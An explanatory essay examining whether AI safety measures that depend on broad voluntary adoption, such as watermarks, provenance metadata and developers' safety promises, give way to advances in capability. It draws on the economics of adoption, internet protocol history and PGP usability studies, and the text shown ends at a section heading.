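# Do AI safety measures that depend on broad voluntary adoption give way to advances in capability?

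## The claim, and which AI safety measures depend on wide adoption

Some AI safety measures work only if many independent companies take part, such as hidden watermarks in AI-generated images or promises among developers to hold back dangerous models. Others need only one company with good enough technology. The claim is that measures needing wide cooperation tend to give way to advances in technology, which either make them unnecessary or defeat them. This claim has no single author or agreed wording, and is best treated as a hypothesis.

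An AI image generator can attach a signed record to a picture file, stating which system made the picture and when. The best-known format comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. The record reaches a viewer only if the generator writes it, every editing program preserves it when someone crops or re-saves the picture, and the platform where someone posts the picture keeps the record, reads it, and displays it. If one messaging app drops the record while compressing the file, the picture looks exactly like one that never had a record.

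Now suppose the platform instead runs a detector, a program that estimates from the pixels alone whether an AI made the picture. This doesn't require generators to mark their pictures or editing programs to preserve the marks. An accurate detector helps the platform's users the day the platform starts using it, but cooperation from others can't make up for an inaccurate one.

The signed record is a *coordination-dependent measure*, meaning that it works only if many independent parties adopt it. The detector is a *capability-dependent measure*, which one organisation can make work alone once its technology is good enough.

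Coordination here means that companies act in compatible ways, not just that they all act. California's 2024 law on AI output required large generators to hide a mark in what they produce, but did not require a common format. A follow-up law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), required large platforms to look for marks from January 2027, but only those in widely adopted formats. Every company could therefore have obeyed both laws without viewers learning anything from the marks. The state senator behind the 2024 law pointed to this gap in a statement for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend that law. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), generators' marks must now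 comply with industry standards or work alongside them.

### Most measures lie somewhere in between

A measure's purpose, as much as its technique, determines whether it depends on coordination. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator places in its output. A company can watermark its own pictures and check for the mark later without anyone's help, as long as it only needs to know whether its own system made them. The European Union has companies answer that question. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2026) commits each signatory to providing a detection tool for content from its own system.

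Someone who comes across a picture online usually wants to know whether *any* AI made it. Answering "no" with confidence requires every generator to use marks and the person checking to consult every company's tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that under the Code people who check watermarks will currently have to try each system in turn. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make a confident "no" harder still, because users may be able to remove the marking step. For models under open-source licences, Bontcheva and colleagues settle for a note in the documentation asking users to leave metadata marks intact, and they concede that nobody can guarantee downstream users will comply.

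China's rules deliberately mix the two kinds of measure. Under Article 6 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform checks a file's metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it *might* be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it describes the content as *suspected* of being AI-generated. The wording is therefore firmest when the generator has cooperated, and the platform's own detection is a fallback. India's version is simpler. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and then verify the answer, according to SCC Online's summary (2026). Mondaq reports that the rules have applied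 since 20 February 2026.

European drafters gave detectors even less weight. They made it optional to detect content that has lost its marks, because they judged the technology too immature in mid-2026. Bontcheva and colleagues found that in most cases no single marking technique meets the law's four tests (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability), so signatories generally have to combine signed metadata with a watermark.

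One reason for caution is the false-positive rate, the share of human-made or unmarked items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a small rate can produce many false flags on a large platform. If a platform receives a million human-made pictures and 50,000 AI-made ones a day, a detector that catches 90% of the AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 45,000 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Nearly one in five flagged pictures would be human-made.

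The line is also less clear when a measure relies on a gatekeeper, a firm such as a browser maker or search engine whose single decision changes what many others do. China's measures use app stores as gatekeepers by requiring them to check the labelling materials of any app they review that offers generative AI. From January 2027, California will forbid sites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering systems that leave out the required marks. In both cases thousands of developers still have to act, but a much smaller number of firms can make them do so.

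### Non-adoption, substitution and circumvention

A coordination-dependent measure can fail because too few parties take part, regardless of technological progress. This is *non-adoption*. Suppose platforms strip signed records from pictures for ten years because preserving them takes engineering time and earns no money. The measure would fail even if AI did not advance during that time.

*Substitution* happens when a measure fails because new technology does the same job without anyone's cooperation. For example, if a detector could identify AI-made pictures almost without error, platforms would no longer need image generators to mark them.

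*Circumvention* is failure because new technology defeats the measure or lets people avoid it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an odd case in which someone feeds a genuine photograph into a generator, which returns it unchanged except for a watermark that wrongly identifies it as fake.

We can tell these apart by asking whether the measure would have failed even if technology had stopped advancing on the day it started. If so, the case supports the view that getting many independent parties to cooperate is hard, which may well be true but is not evidence about capability. Only substitution and circumvention require technology to advance, so only they support the claim.

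Some failures are hard to classify as either non-adoption or the result of advances in capability. A web publisher who expects search engines to understand ordinary text may never add machine-readable descriptions to a page. This looks like non-adoption, but the cause is a substitute that the publisher expects. Such a case supports the claim only if there is evidence that publishers held back for that reason, and not because the work was tedious. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because a person who runs an unmarked generator at home has both stayed out of the marking scheme and used new technology to avoid it. Capability is the cause if all the good generators carried marks until a downloadable rival caught up, but not if the developer of a popular model simply never added a mark.

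Substitution and circumvention also have opposite implications for safety. After substitution, viewers still find out what they wanted to know by another route, but after circumvention they either find out nothing or trust a misleading mark. Someone could therefore accept the claim in full and still not know whether to worry, because it covers both cases.

### Who has to act, and who gains

Like watermarks and signed records (*provenance metadata*), four other measures need more than one party to take part. Platform labels are visible notices that an AI made or altered some content. Model cards are documents in which a developer describes a model's intended use, tests and limits. Crawler instructions are requests that automated programs leave certain parts of a website alone, usually placed in a file called robots.txt. Safety promises are developers' public commitments about when they will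 hold a model back.

| Measure | Who must act | If one party stays out | Who gains by acting | Voluntary or required, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Makers of generators; whoever checks the marks | Its output passes as unmarked, so a missing mark proves little | Mainly viewers and platforms; the generator's maker bears the cost | EU law requires machine-readable marking, and signatories of its Code mostly use watermarks; California requires hidden marks in pictures, audio and video; China only encourages watermarks |
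| Provenance metadata | Generators, cameras, editing programs, platforms | The record can vanish at that step | Photographers and publishers who want to prove origin | China requires it of generators; in the EU the Code specifies it; duties on California's platforms start in 2027 |
| Platform labels | Platforms, and often uploaders | That platform's users see no notice | Viewers; the platform risks annoying uploaders | China requires them of platforms; EU law puts the duty on professional users of AI; California's platforms follow in 2027 |
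| Model cards | Each developer | Readers know less about that one model | Customers and researchers; the developer gains some credibility | Mostly voluntary; California requires similar reports from frontier developers |
| Crawler instructions | Website owners and crawler operators | One crawler takes the pages anyway | Website owners; the operator gives up data | Mostly voluntary; EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to honour copyright opt-outs |
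| Safety promises | All leading developers | It may gain a lead, which puts pressure on the rest | The public; the developer gains most if rivals follow | Promises are voluntary; California requires safety frameworks from the largest developers |

Model cards depend little on wide adoption. A single card is useful to a customer of that model even if no other developer writes one, and wide adoption mostly adds the ability to compare models. Safety promises depend on it heavily, and some developers have said so in writing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes a July 2026 meeting between the EU's AI Office and signatories of a separate code for general-purpose models. They discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider deploying an unsafe model if competitors had begun to do so. The AI Office replied that developers could invoke such clauses only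 in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Partial adoption of visible labels can even do harm. In the statement on the amending bill, California's senator warned that labels on some content imply that everything without a label is authentic. Viewers who have learned to look for the label are easier to fool with pictures from generators outside the scheme.

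Several of these measures are now only partly voluntary, because the law often requires one step and leaves the next optional. The EU's duty to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The grace period for systems already on the market expired on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Code that specifies how to mark output is voluntary, but a company that has not signed it must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November.

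European rules put less pressure on other parts of the chain. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata on those services. The law firm William Fry explains that a generative system must mark its output, but a firm that supplies only the underlying model is merely encouraged to build marking in. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun is outside the AI Act altogether.

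Documents that developers published by custom have started to become legal requirements in a similarly piecemeal way. California now requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, and larger ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen says a model card can satisfy these duties. Brookings describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something outsiders can monitor and enforce.

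Crawler instructions lack an agreed meaning. An Internet Architecture Board workshop, in a report published by the RFC Editor, found in 2024 that AI crawler operators had not coordinated their use of robots.txt and treated it very differently. Rival opt-out formats have multiplied since then, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists C2PA's among them. The picture-industry association CEPIC reports that the European Commission has consulted on a list of formats that model makers should respect.

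### What would count as evidence

The order of events matters most. A strong example supporting the claim would be a measure that had spread widely, perhaps past *critical mass* (the share of adopters above which further adoption sustains itself), and then lost its users after one organisation's technology began to do the same job. The example would be stronger if users said they left because of that technology. A measure that nearly everyone adopted and that new technology then broke would also support the claim.

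A measure whose adoption stalled years before any rival technology existed would count against the claim. So would a measure that spread and lasted even though a capable alternative was available that one party could use alone. The claim also needs a comparison with failures among measures that depend on capability, since many detectors and filters perform poorly even without a rival standard. Finally, advances in capability sometimes make coordination easier, for example when a gatekeeper can switch a measure on for millions of people because the software has become fast and free.

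Once a government requires companies to mark their AI output, the fact that they keep marking it shows little about voluntary adoption. The passage of such a law is some evidence that voluntary adoption had stalled, but weak evidence, because legislatures also write existing habits into law.

Testing the claim on past technologies also risks a biased sample, because the famous failures come to mind first. People wrote eloquently in favor of PGP, a program for encrypting email, and the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines, and later wrote about why they failed. The shared character encoding that lets a phone in Lagos display a message typed in Seoul needed enormous cooperation and succeeded, but almost nobody thinks about it. When a large firm switches a standard on for everyone, people may even remember the success as that firm's product.

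Failures are harder to find among measures that don't depend on wide adoption. A company that builds a detector and shelves it because it flags too many innocent users doesn't have to announce this, whereas a failed standard leaves behind public drafts and mailing lists. Both gaps in the record make the claim look stronger than it may be. A partial remedy is to choose cases by how they work before looking at how they ended, and to compare each famous failure with a measure from the same years that needed the same kind of cooperation. Even then, a handful of cases can show how a measure failed, but can't establish the failure rate for measures of that kind.

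## Why adoption stalls or spreads: the economics worked out from 1965 to 2008

Economists and sociologists worked out why useful measures fail to spread decades before AI-generated images needed marking. Few of their explanations involve advancing technology, so together they are the main alternative to the claim that voluntary AI safety measures give way to advances in capability.

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It argues that the self-interested members of a large group won't act on their common interest unless someone coerces them or gives them a separate reason to help, although people often assume that a group will act on its interests much as one person would. Olson's entry on *Collective Action* in the 2018 edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* explains that members get the benefit whether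 or not they helped, and that no one member's effort can secure it. Economists call this *free riding*. For example, a company that doesn't pay to mark its pictures still gains if other companies' marks keep the public willing to trust pictures online.

Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. But *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Olson also allowed that small groups can often cooperate, and so can groups with *selective incentives*, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member helped.

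### When joining pays only if others join

Free riders want a measure to succeed without them. Someone deciding whether to buy an early telephone has a different problem, because a telephone is useless to people who don't own one and of very little use to the first owner. Telephones have a *network effect*, which means that a product or standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

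Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. In their model, a buyer will pay a basic amount plus an extra amount that depends on how large the buyer expects the network to become. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. With the same costs and tastes, different expectations can leave several firms in the market.

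Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist making their products work with those of other firms, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole, while small firms tend to favour it. A company whose watermark checker is already popular might have the same reason to keep its format to itself.

A small example shows how adoption can stall. Suppose that a party adopts a standard if

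a + b·s > c

where *a* is the benefit it gets even if nobody else adopts, *s* is the share of parties that have adopted, *b·s* is the benefit that comes from their adoption, and *c* is the cost. Let a = 1, b = 10 and c = 4. The first adopter gets about 1 and pays 4, so nobody wants to go first. Solving 1 + 10s = 4 gives s = 0.3, which is the critical mass. If 20% have adopted, each adopter gets 3 for a cost of 4, so adopters leave and the share slides back towards zero. If 40% have adopted, each gets 5, so others join until everyone has adopted and each party is ahead by 7. The same standard can end up with no users or with all of them.

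Now raise *a* to 5. The first adopter already comes out ahead, and adoption starts from zero without any need for a critical mass. (Search engines later tried this with web publishers, displaying richer results for pages that carried machine-readable descriptions.) Technology can change the other numbers too:

| Case | a | b | c | Share needed for adoption to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
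| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 4 | 30% |
| Adopting has a large private benefit | 5 | 10 | 4 | None |
| Better software halves the cost | 1 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| A rival tool does 60% of the shared job | 1 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| A rival tool does 80% of the shared job | 1 | 2 | 4 | Out of reach |

The last two rows show substitution in this model. A detector that does most of what marks do makes other people's marks less valuable, so *b* falls. A standard with 60% adoption is safe in the starting case, but it unravels once *b* has dropped to 4. If *b* drops to 2, adopters lose money even when everyone takes part. A standard that starts below 30% adoption fails to spread even if none of the numbers change. The third row shows that advancing technology can also rescue a measure that needs cooperation.

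All of this assumes that only adopters enjoy the shared benefit. That is roughly true of encrypted email, which a person can't read without the right software. It is less true of safety promises, because a developer that promises nothing still benefits from its rivals' restraint. If non-adopters also receive *b·s*, it drops out of the comparison, and a party's choice depends only on whether *a* exceeds *c*. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 4, each party gains about 3 by quitting, whether 10% or 90% of the others have adopted, so there is no critical mass beyond which adoption sustains itself. Each party would still be 7 better off under universal adoption than under no adoption.

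Adoption is easier in small groups, as Olson expected. In a group of N, a party that adopts raises the share of adopters by 1/N, which is worth 10/N to itself. That is 3.33 in a group of three, enough to cover the shortfall of 3, but only 2.5 in a group of four. With these numbers, three developers would each keep the promise voluntarily, but four would not.

Uncertainty about what others want can stop adoption even when everyone wants it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry can stay stuck on an old standard when a better one is available, because firms that are unsure what the others want may each wait for someone else to move first. They called this *excess inertia*. It doesn't occur when firms have identical preferences and all know this, since each can count on the rest to follow.

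The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought these problems were less serious, arguing that ownership and contracts can solve many of them. A company that owns a whole network can pay early users to join and earn the money back later. This objection has less force for open standards, which have no owner to make that investment. Ozment and Schechter (2006) pointed out in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that private payments between users are also hard to arrange, because the gains are often spread thinly over many people.

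### Why similar groups can end up far apart

Real adopters differ, and small differences can matter a great deal. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's *threshold* as the share of the group that must act before that person will. Everyone in the example above had the same threshold, (c − a)/b, or 30%. Granovetter let thresholds vary from person to person and used a potential riot as the illustration.

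Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so there is 1 rioter instead of 100.

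The same thing happens in a less artificial crowd. Granovetter also drew thresholds from a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that point it jumped to nearly 100, even though the average person was no more willing to riot than before. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling reached a related result at about the same time by showing that one set of preferences can support several stable outcomes.

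Chance alone can lead two groups from the same population to different outcomes. Granovetter supposed that a crowd of 100 gathers at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. The probability that the crowd contains nobody willing to start is 0.37, and the probability that it contains exactly one such person and nobody willing to follow is 0.14. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly mirrored the city.

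A standard that failed with a few thousand users may have had a public nearly as willing to adopt it as one that spread worldwide, so the failure alone is limited evidence of how willing people were. The model explains particular failures too easily, because observers seldom know people's thresholds in advance and can always suppose a gap between them afterwards. It is more useful for suggesting what to try. A campaign aimed at the few parties who would fill a gap may achieve more than one that makes everybody slightly keener.

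### Weakest links and best shots

Some measures also differ in how individual efforts combine. In economics, a *public good* is something that benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that its total amount was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The amount everyone gets depends on the smallest contribution for a *weakest-link* good, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, and on the largest single contribution for a *best-shot* good.

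*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applied these ideas to computer systems whose safety depends on many programmers and administrators. It compared such a system to a city's defences, where safety might depend on the total work that people put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

If coordination-dependent measures are weakest links, which fail unless every firm complies, and capability-dependent measures are best shots, which need only one firm to succeed, then the capability-dependent measures can be far more likely to work. Suppose 50 firms act independently, and each complies with a marking rule with probability 0.95. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. If each firm instead has only a 5% chance of finding a defence that protects everyone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For universal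 compliance to have a 90% chance, each firm would have to comply with probability of about 0.998.

These figures depend on the firms acting independently, which they often don't. They may use the same software library, answer to the same regulator or try the same research idea. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance that all 50 comply would be 95%, and the chance that any of them finds the defence would be only 5%. Reality is presumably somewhere between these cases, so the gap between 7.7% and 92% is an upper estimate of capability's advantage, and common rules or shared tools narrow it.

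The arithmetic also treats effort as given. In a best-shot case, firms have good reason to leave the work to others. Varian showed that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes, and that it does too little because it ignores what others would gain. If 40 of the 50 firms stop looking for a defence, the chance that at least one of the remaining ten finds it falls to 40%. A weakest-link good is harder to free-ride on, because a party that does less lowers the quality of what it receives itself. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short by less in weakest-link cases than in ordinary ones, and by more in best-shot cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which players contributed in sequence, strongly supported this. Incentives alone therefore favour weakest-link goods over best-shot ones, the reverse of what the arithmetic suggests.

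In Varian's model, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows if members' costs differ, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone for whom the effort is very expensive. If all the members are identical, adding more doesn't affect reliability. Varian also found that making parties pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort in such a system. Making them pay only if they fell below a set standard of care can produce it, and each party then knows what to expect from the others. Laws that specify how companies must mark AI output at least supply such a standard.

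Few of these measures are true weakest links. Cornes and Hartley (2007) studied "weaker-link" goods, of which Hirshleifer's weakest link is the extreme case. At 95% compliance, an average of two or three firms out of 50 hold out, but the other firms' marks are still useful. Suppose that half of all pictures are AI-made and that 95% of those carry a mark. Out of 1,000 pictures, 500 are human-made, 475 are AI-made and marked, and 25 are AI-made but unmarked. A viewer who sees an unmarked picture can put the chance that AI made it at 25 in 525, or just under 5%, compared with 50% before checking for a mark.

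That calculation fails when people deliberately pick one of the two or three generators that don't add marks. The same measure can therefore be useful for routine disclosure at 95% adoption, while preventing deliberate fraud remains close to a weakest-link problem.

Best shots have a similar complication. The 92% was the chance that at least one firm finds the defence, but other firms' users benefit only if the finder shares it. If platforms keep their detectors to themselves, a person who uses only one of the 50 has a 5% chance of protection. If the finder shares it, the other 49 firms still have to install it. That is another adoption problem, though usually an easier one, because each firm benefits as soon as it switches the tool on.

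### What engineers learned from internet protocols

By the early 2000s, people who designed security for the internet had run into these problems repeatedly. Ozment and Schechter built a model much like the worked example above, with a tipping point where the benefit of adopting overtakes the cost, and used it to compare ways of reaching that point. A government can require everyone to adopt, or require only enough parties to pass the tipping point and leave the rest to follow. In the worked example, any fine above 3 would persuade even the first party to adopt. Designers can bundle the technology with something people already want, or aim it at large organisations that benefit from using it internally, as companies benefited from fax machines between their own offices. Groups can agree to adopt together, or a government or industry body can subsidise adoption.

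Some of these had already been tried. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. Merchants and banks complied, but by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates a site needs for HTTPS, compared with 40 million registered .com names alone. The mandate had covered too few sites to lead the rest to adopt HTTPS. Browser makers later pushed much harder for it.

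SSH, a secure way to control a distant computer, spread far more easily. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, found that network effects had not held it back significantly and that it was easier to use than telnet, the insecure tool it largely replaced. Ozment and Schechter add that people mostly used SSH to reach their own organisation's machines. One organisation could switch and get almost the full benefit immediately, whatever the rest of the internet did.

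Ozment and Schechter also identified a special difficulty with *authentication*, which lets the receiver of a message verify who sent it. Suppose Bob gets an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. He should reject it as a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but accept it if she has never adopted signing. If he doesn't know which is true, he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the value of signatures, or reject it and lose email from everyone who hasn't adopted them. Ozment and Schechter proposed that adopters announce their policy in a signed public directory, where Bob could look Alice up.

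Marks on AI output have the same difficulty, and the directory helps with only part of it. A photograph attributed to a particular news agency is like Alice's email, because a viewer could check whether that agency signs everything it publishes. An anonymous picture has no named source to look up. Even a viewer who knows that forty generators always add marks can't tell from that whether this picture came from one of them.

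*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), also known as RFC 5218, draws lessons for engineers who write internet standards. It ranks two factors above the rest for a protocol's initial success. The protocol should meet a real need, and it should be *incrementally deployable*, which means that early adopters benefit even while the rest of the internet doesn't support it. Adoption is easiest when the people who do the work are also the ones who benefit. Watermarks do poorly by this standard, because the generator's maker does the work and mainly viewers and platforms benefit.

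Engineers often blame a protocol's failure to spread on a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody adopts it because nobody else has. Thaler and Aboba regard this as a symptom. In the terms of the worked example, the cause is that *a* is too small.

Good design mattered little to a protocol's initial adoption. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly and had serious security flaws. It still spread widely because it offered some protection when there was no alternative, and the owner of each wireless network could turn it on independently. Thaler and Aboba say they included enough case studies to justify their conclusions, which isn't the same as a neutral sample. One of their eight cases is also an exception, because IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that became standard, could not be deployed incrementally, but the network was then small enough for everyone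 to switch at once.

Multicast comes closest to the claim. It lets a sender transmit one copy of a video to thousands of viewers, with routers duplicating it where paths divide. Every router between the sender and a viewer had to support it, so many network operators had to cooperate. They bore much of the cost, while applications got most of the benefit, and some operators would have lost revenue because they charged for bandwidth. The industry mostly had applications send separate copies instead, which did not require routers to support multicast.

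Multicast, a coordinated design, had lost to sending separate copies, which applications could do without the network operators. Sending separate copies was cruder and used more bandwidth, so multicast did not lose to a more advanced technology. Network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, spread for a similar reason. Anyone short of addresses could install it without asking even their service provider, although it behaved unpredictably and broke some applications.

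## PGP and encrypted email, 1991 to the present

The companies that store and forward an ordinary email can read it. PGP, short for "Pretty Good Privacy", is a free program, released by the programmer Phil Zimmermann in June 1991, that scrambles a message on the sender's computer so that only the recipient can unscramble it. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, recalls that human rights groups documenting war crimes in Guatemala used it, as did the political resistance in Burma. Those users had strong reasons to put up with its difficulties, but most people who send email have never used PGP or anything like it.

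### What both correspondents have to do

PGP generates two matching keys, both long numbers, for each user. Anyone can lock a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key can unlock it.

Before Alice can send Bob an encrypted email, Bob must install PGP or a compatible program, generate his keys, protect the private one with a passphrase and get the public one to her, perhaps by uploading it to a *key server*, a public database of keys. Alice then has to find Bob's public key, check that it is really his, and encrypt her message with it. If she wants an encrypted reply, she must also have generated her own keys and shared the public one.

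If Bob hasn't created a key, Alice can't encrypt a message to him, whatever her effort or skill. The benefit to someone who adopts alone, *a* in the worked example from the economics of adoption, is therefore close to zero. Alice can still *sign* her email, which attaches a code made with her private key that shows who wrote it. Bob can read a signed message without PGP, but he can't check the signature.

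The awkward part of using PGP is checking that a key belongs to the person it names. An impostor could upload a key under Bob's name, and Alice would then encrypt her message so that the impostor could read it and Bob couldn't. The safest remedy is for Alice and Bob to compare keys in person or by phone, but this quickly becomes impractical as a group grows. Ten people who all want to write to each other need 45 comparisons, and a hundred need 4,950.

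PGP 2.0, released in September 1992, offered a way round this, the *web of trust*. Suppose Bob has never met Alice, but Charlie has checked her key and signed it. If Bob has told PGP that he trusts Charlie to check keys carefully, PGP will treat Alice's key as valid. According to the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust*, one signature from a fully trusted person is enough, as are three or more from marginally trusted people. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich and Holz, 2011) explains that any user can vouch for any other, whereas rival systems rely on official certification authorities. If everyone in a group of a hundred trusts the same person to check keys, 99 meetings can replace the 4,950.

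The web of trust was hard to use. Users had to distinguish "this key belongs to Alice" from "I trust Alice to vouch for other people's keys", and the O'Reilly chapter *Trust, Validity, and Authority* says that even experts sometimes confuse the two. The system didn't help newcomers whose keys nobody had signed. Users also had no reliable way to warn others about a stolen key. Zimmermann's 1995 user guide advised victims to "spread the word and hope everyone hears about it". *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), a review of decades of work on the problem, concluded that the web of trust had largely failed outside small, isolated communities, and counted Zimmermann among the experts who were abandoning PGP.

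### Two tests with novices

The best-known explanation for PGP's failure is that people couldn't work out how to use it. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested this on PGP 5.0, which they chose because its interface looked good by the standards of consumer software. They recruited 12 regular email users, including programmers, a medical student and a writer. None could explain the difference between public and private keys beforehand.

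Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send five colleagues a secret itinerary in a signed, encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. A researcher played all five colleagues by email, answering questions and complaining about messages the colleagues couldn't decrypt.

Four of the 12 sent the team a correctly encrypted message. Three emailed the secret unencrypted. Two realised their mistake immediately, but the third seemed to think the program had encrypted the message automatically. The most common error was conceptual. Seven people encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Another generated a new key pair for each colleague instead of using the colleagues' own keys. Eight participants obtained their colleagues' real keys, but only three of them worried about whether the keys were genuine,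 and none of those three used the ratings PGP provides for judging this.

The design removed the network problem. All five colleagues already had PGP, their keys were on the server with the campaign manager's signature, and they answered their email. Few real users in 1999 probably had contacts this well prepared. Participants also had a reason to encrypt, because the task required it. Whitten and Tygar's results therefore isolate usability quite well, and show that it was bad enough to stop most novices even under good conditions. The results can't show how many people would have adopted an easier PGP. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that security is usually a secondary goal, and that people sit down at a computer to send email, not to manage their security.

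Later versions of PGP hid more of the encryption process. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng et al., 2006), a pilot study of PGP 9, found that encryption had become so unobtrusive that users weren't sure whether it had happened.

In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) changed the set-up by testing pairs of friends, so neither person was emailing an expert. The 20 participants, all students at one American university, used Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail such as Gmail. One friend had to send the other sensitive tax details, and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. Each pair had between 30 and 45 minutes.

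Only one of the ten pairs succeeded, and they needed the full 45 minutes. They were also the only pair with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography. Of the other nine, only one pair exchanged public keys, and they didn't know what to do next. In two pairs, the person starting the exchange never managed to send anything with Mailvelope. In two others, the recipient didn't realise that they needed to install something to read the scrambled text. One recipient mistook such text for an image garbled in transit. One sender eventually emailed over a private key and its password, which let the friend read the message but defeated the purpose of encrypting it. Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

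Whitten and Tygar's success rate of 4 in 12 is for individuals, while Ruoti and colleagues' rate of 1 in 10 is for pairs, which succeed only if both people do. If each member of a pair independently had a one-in-three chance of success, both would succeed one time in nine, which is close to the rate Ruoti and colleagues found. The samples are too small and the tasks too different to read much into the match, but the arithmetic shows why poor usability is worse for email encryption than for software a person can use alone, such as a spreadsheet. Someone who has mastered PGP still can't use it to exchange encrypted email until the other person can use it too.

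The pairs in Ruoti and colleagues' study had an advantage over real users, because each participant had a friend who had agreed to try, in exchange for $15. One participant said that in real life, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

### What people did with their real email

In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022) measured how often people encrypt email when nobody asks them to, which laboratory tests can't show. Their data came from a large university and covered 37,089 users and 81,612,595 emails over 27 years. They counted both PGP and S/MIME, a rival standard that is built into many common email programs and relies on official authorities to issue certificates confirming whose key is whose.

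Only 5.46% of users, roughly 2,000 people, had ever used S/MIME or PGP. Users were six times as likely to have used S/MIME as PGP. Of the emails, 2.8% were digitally signed and 0.06% were encrypted.

A network effect would produce part of the gap between those percentages. If 5.46% of people can encrypt and people write to each other at random, about 0.3% of messages will be between two people who can both encrypt. Signed messages, which anyone can read, outnumbered encrypted ones by more than 40 to one. This is consistent with the idea that people encrypted less because few of their recipients could use encryption, although signing may also be more common because people can leave it switched on for every message.

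Even S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted an average of only 3.36% of their emails. They had the software, the keys and a correspondent who had them too, so a lack of other users can't explain the low rate.

Stransky and colleagues attribute much of the low use of encryption to the difficulty of managing keys. They found that people who used several email programs signed and encrypted less, which makes sense if someone's private key is on the office computer and the message arrives on their phone. But low demand would produce the same figure. Most emails between colleagues are about things like meeting times, and email records don't show whether people wanted to encrypt the messages they sent unencrypted. Programs that use S/MIME also typically attach the sender's certificate to signed messages, so two people can exchange certificates without either intending to encrypt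 anything.

The figures cover one university and average over a period that began when hardly anyone had heard of email encryption, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for journalists or banks, or for the public today. But they measure ordinary use by educated people over a long period far better than a laboratory study could.

### Usability, partners, demand and providers

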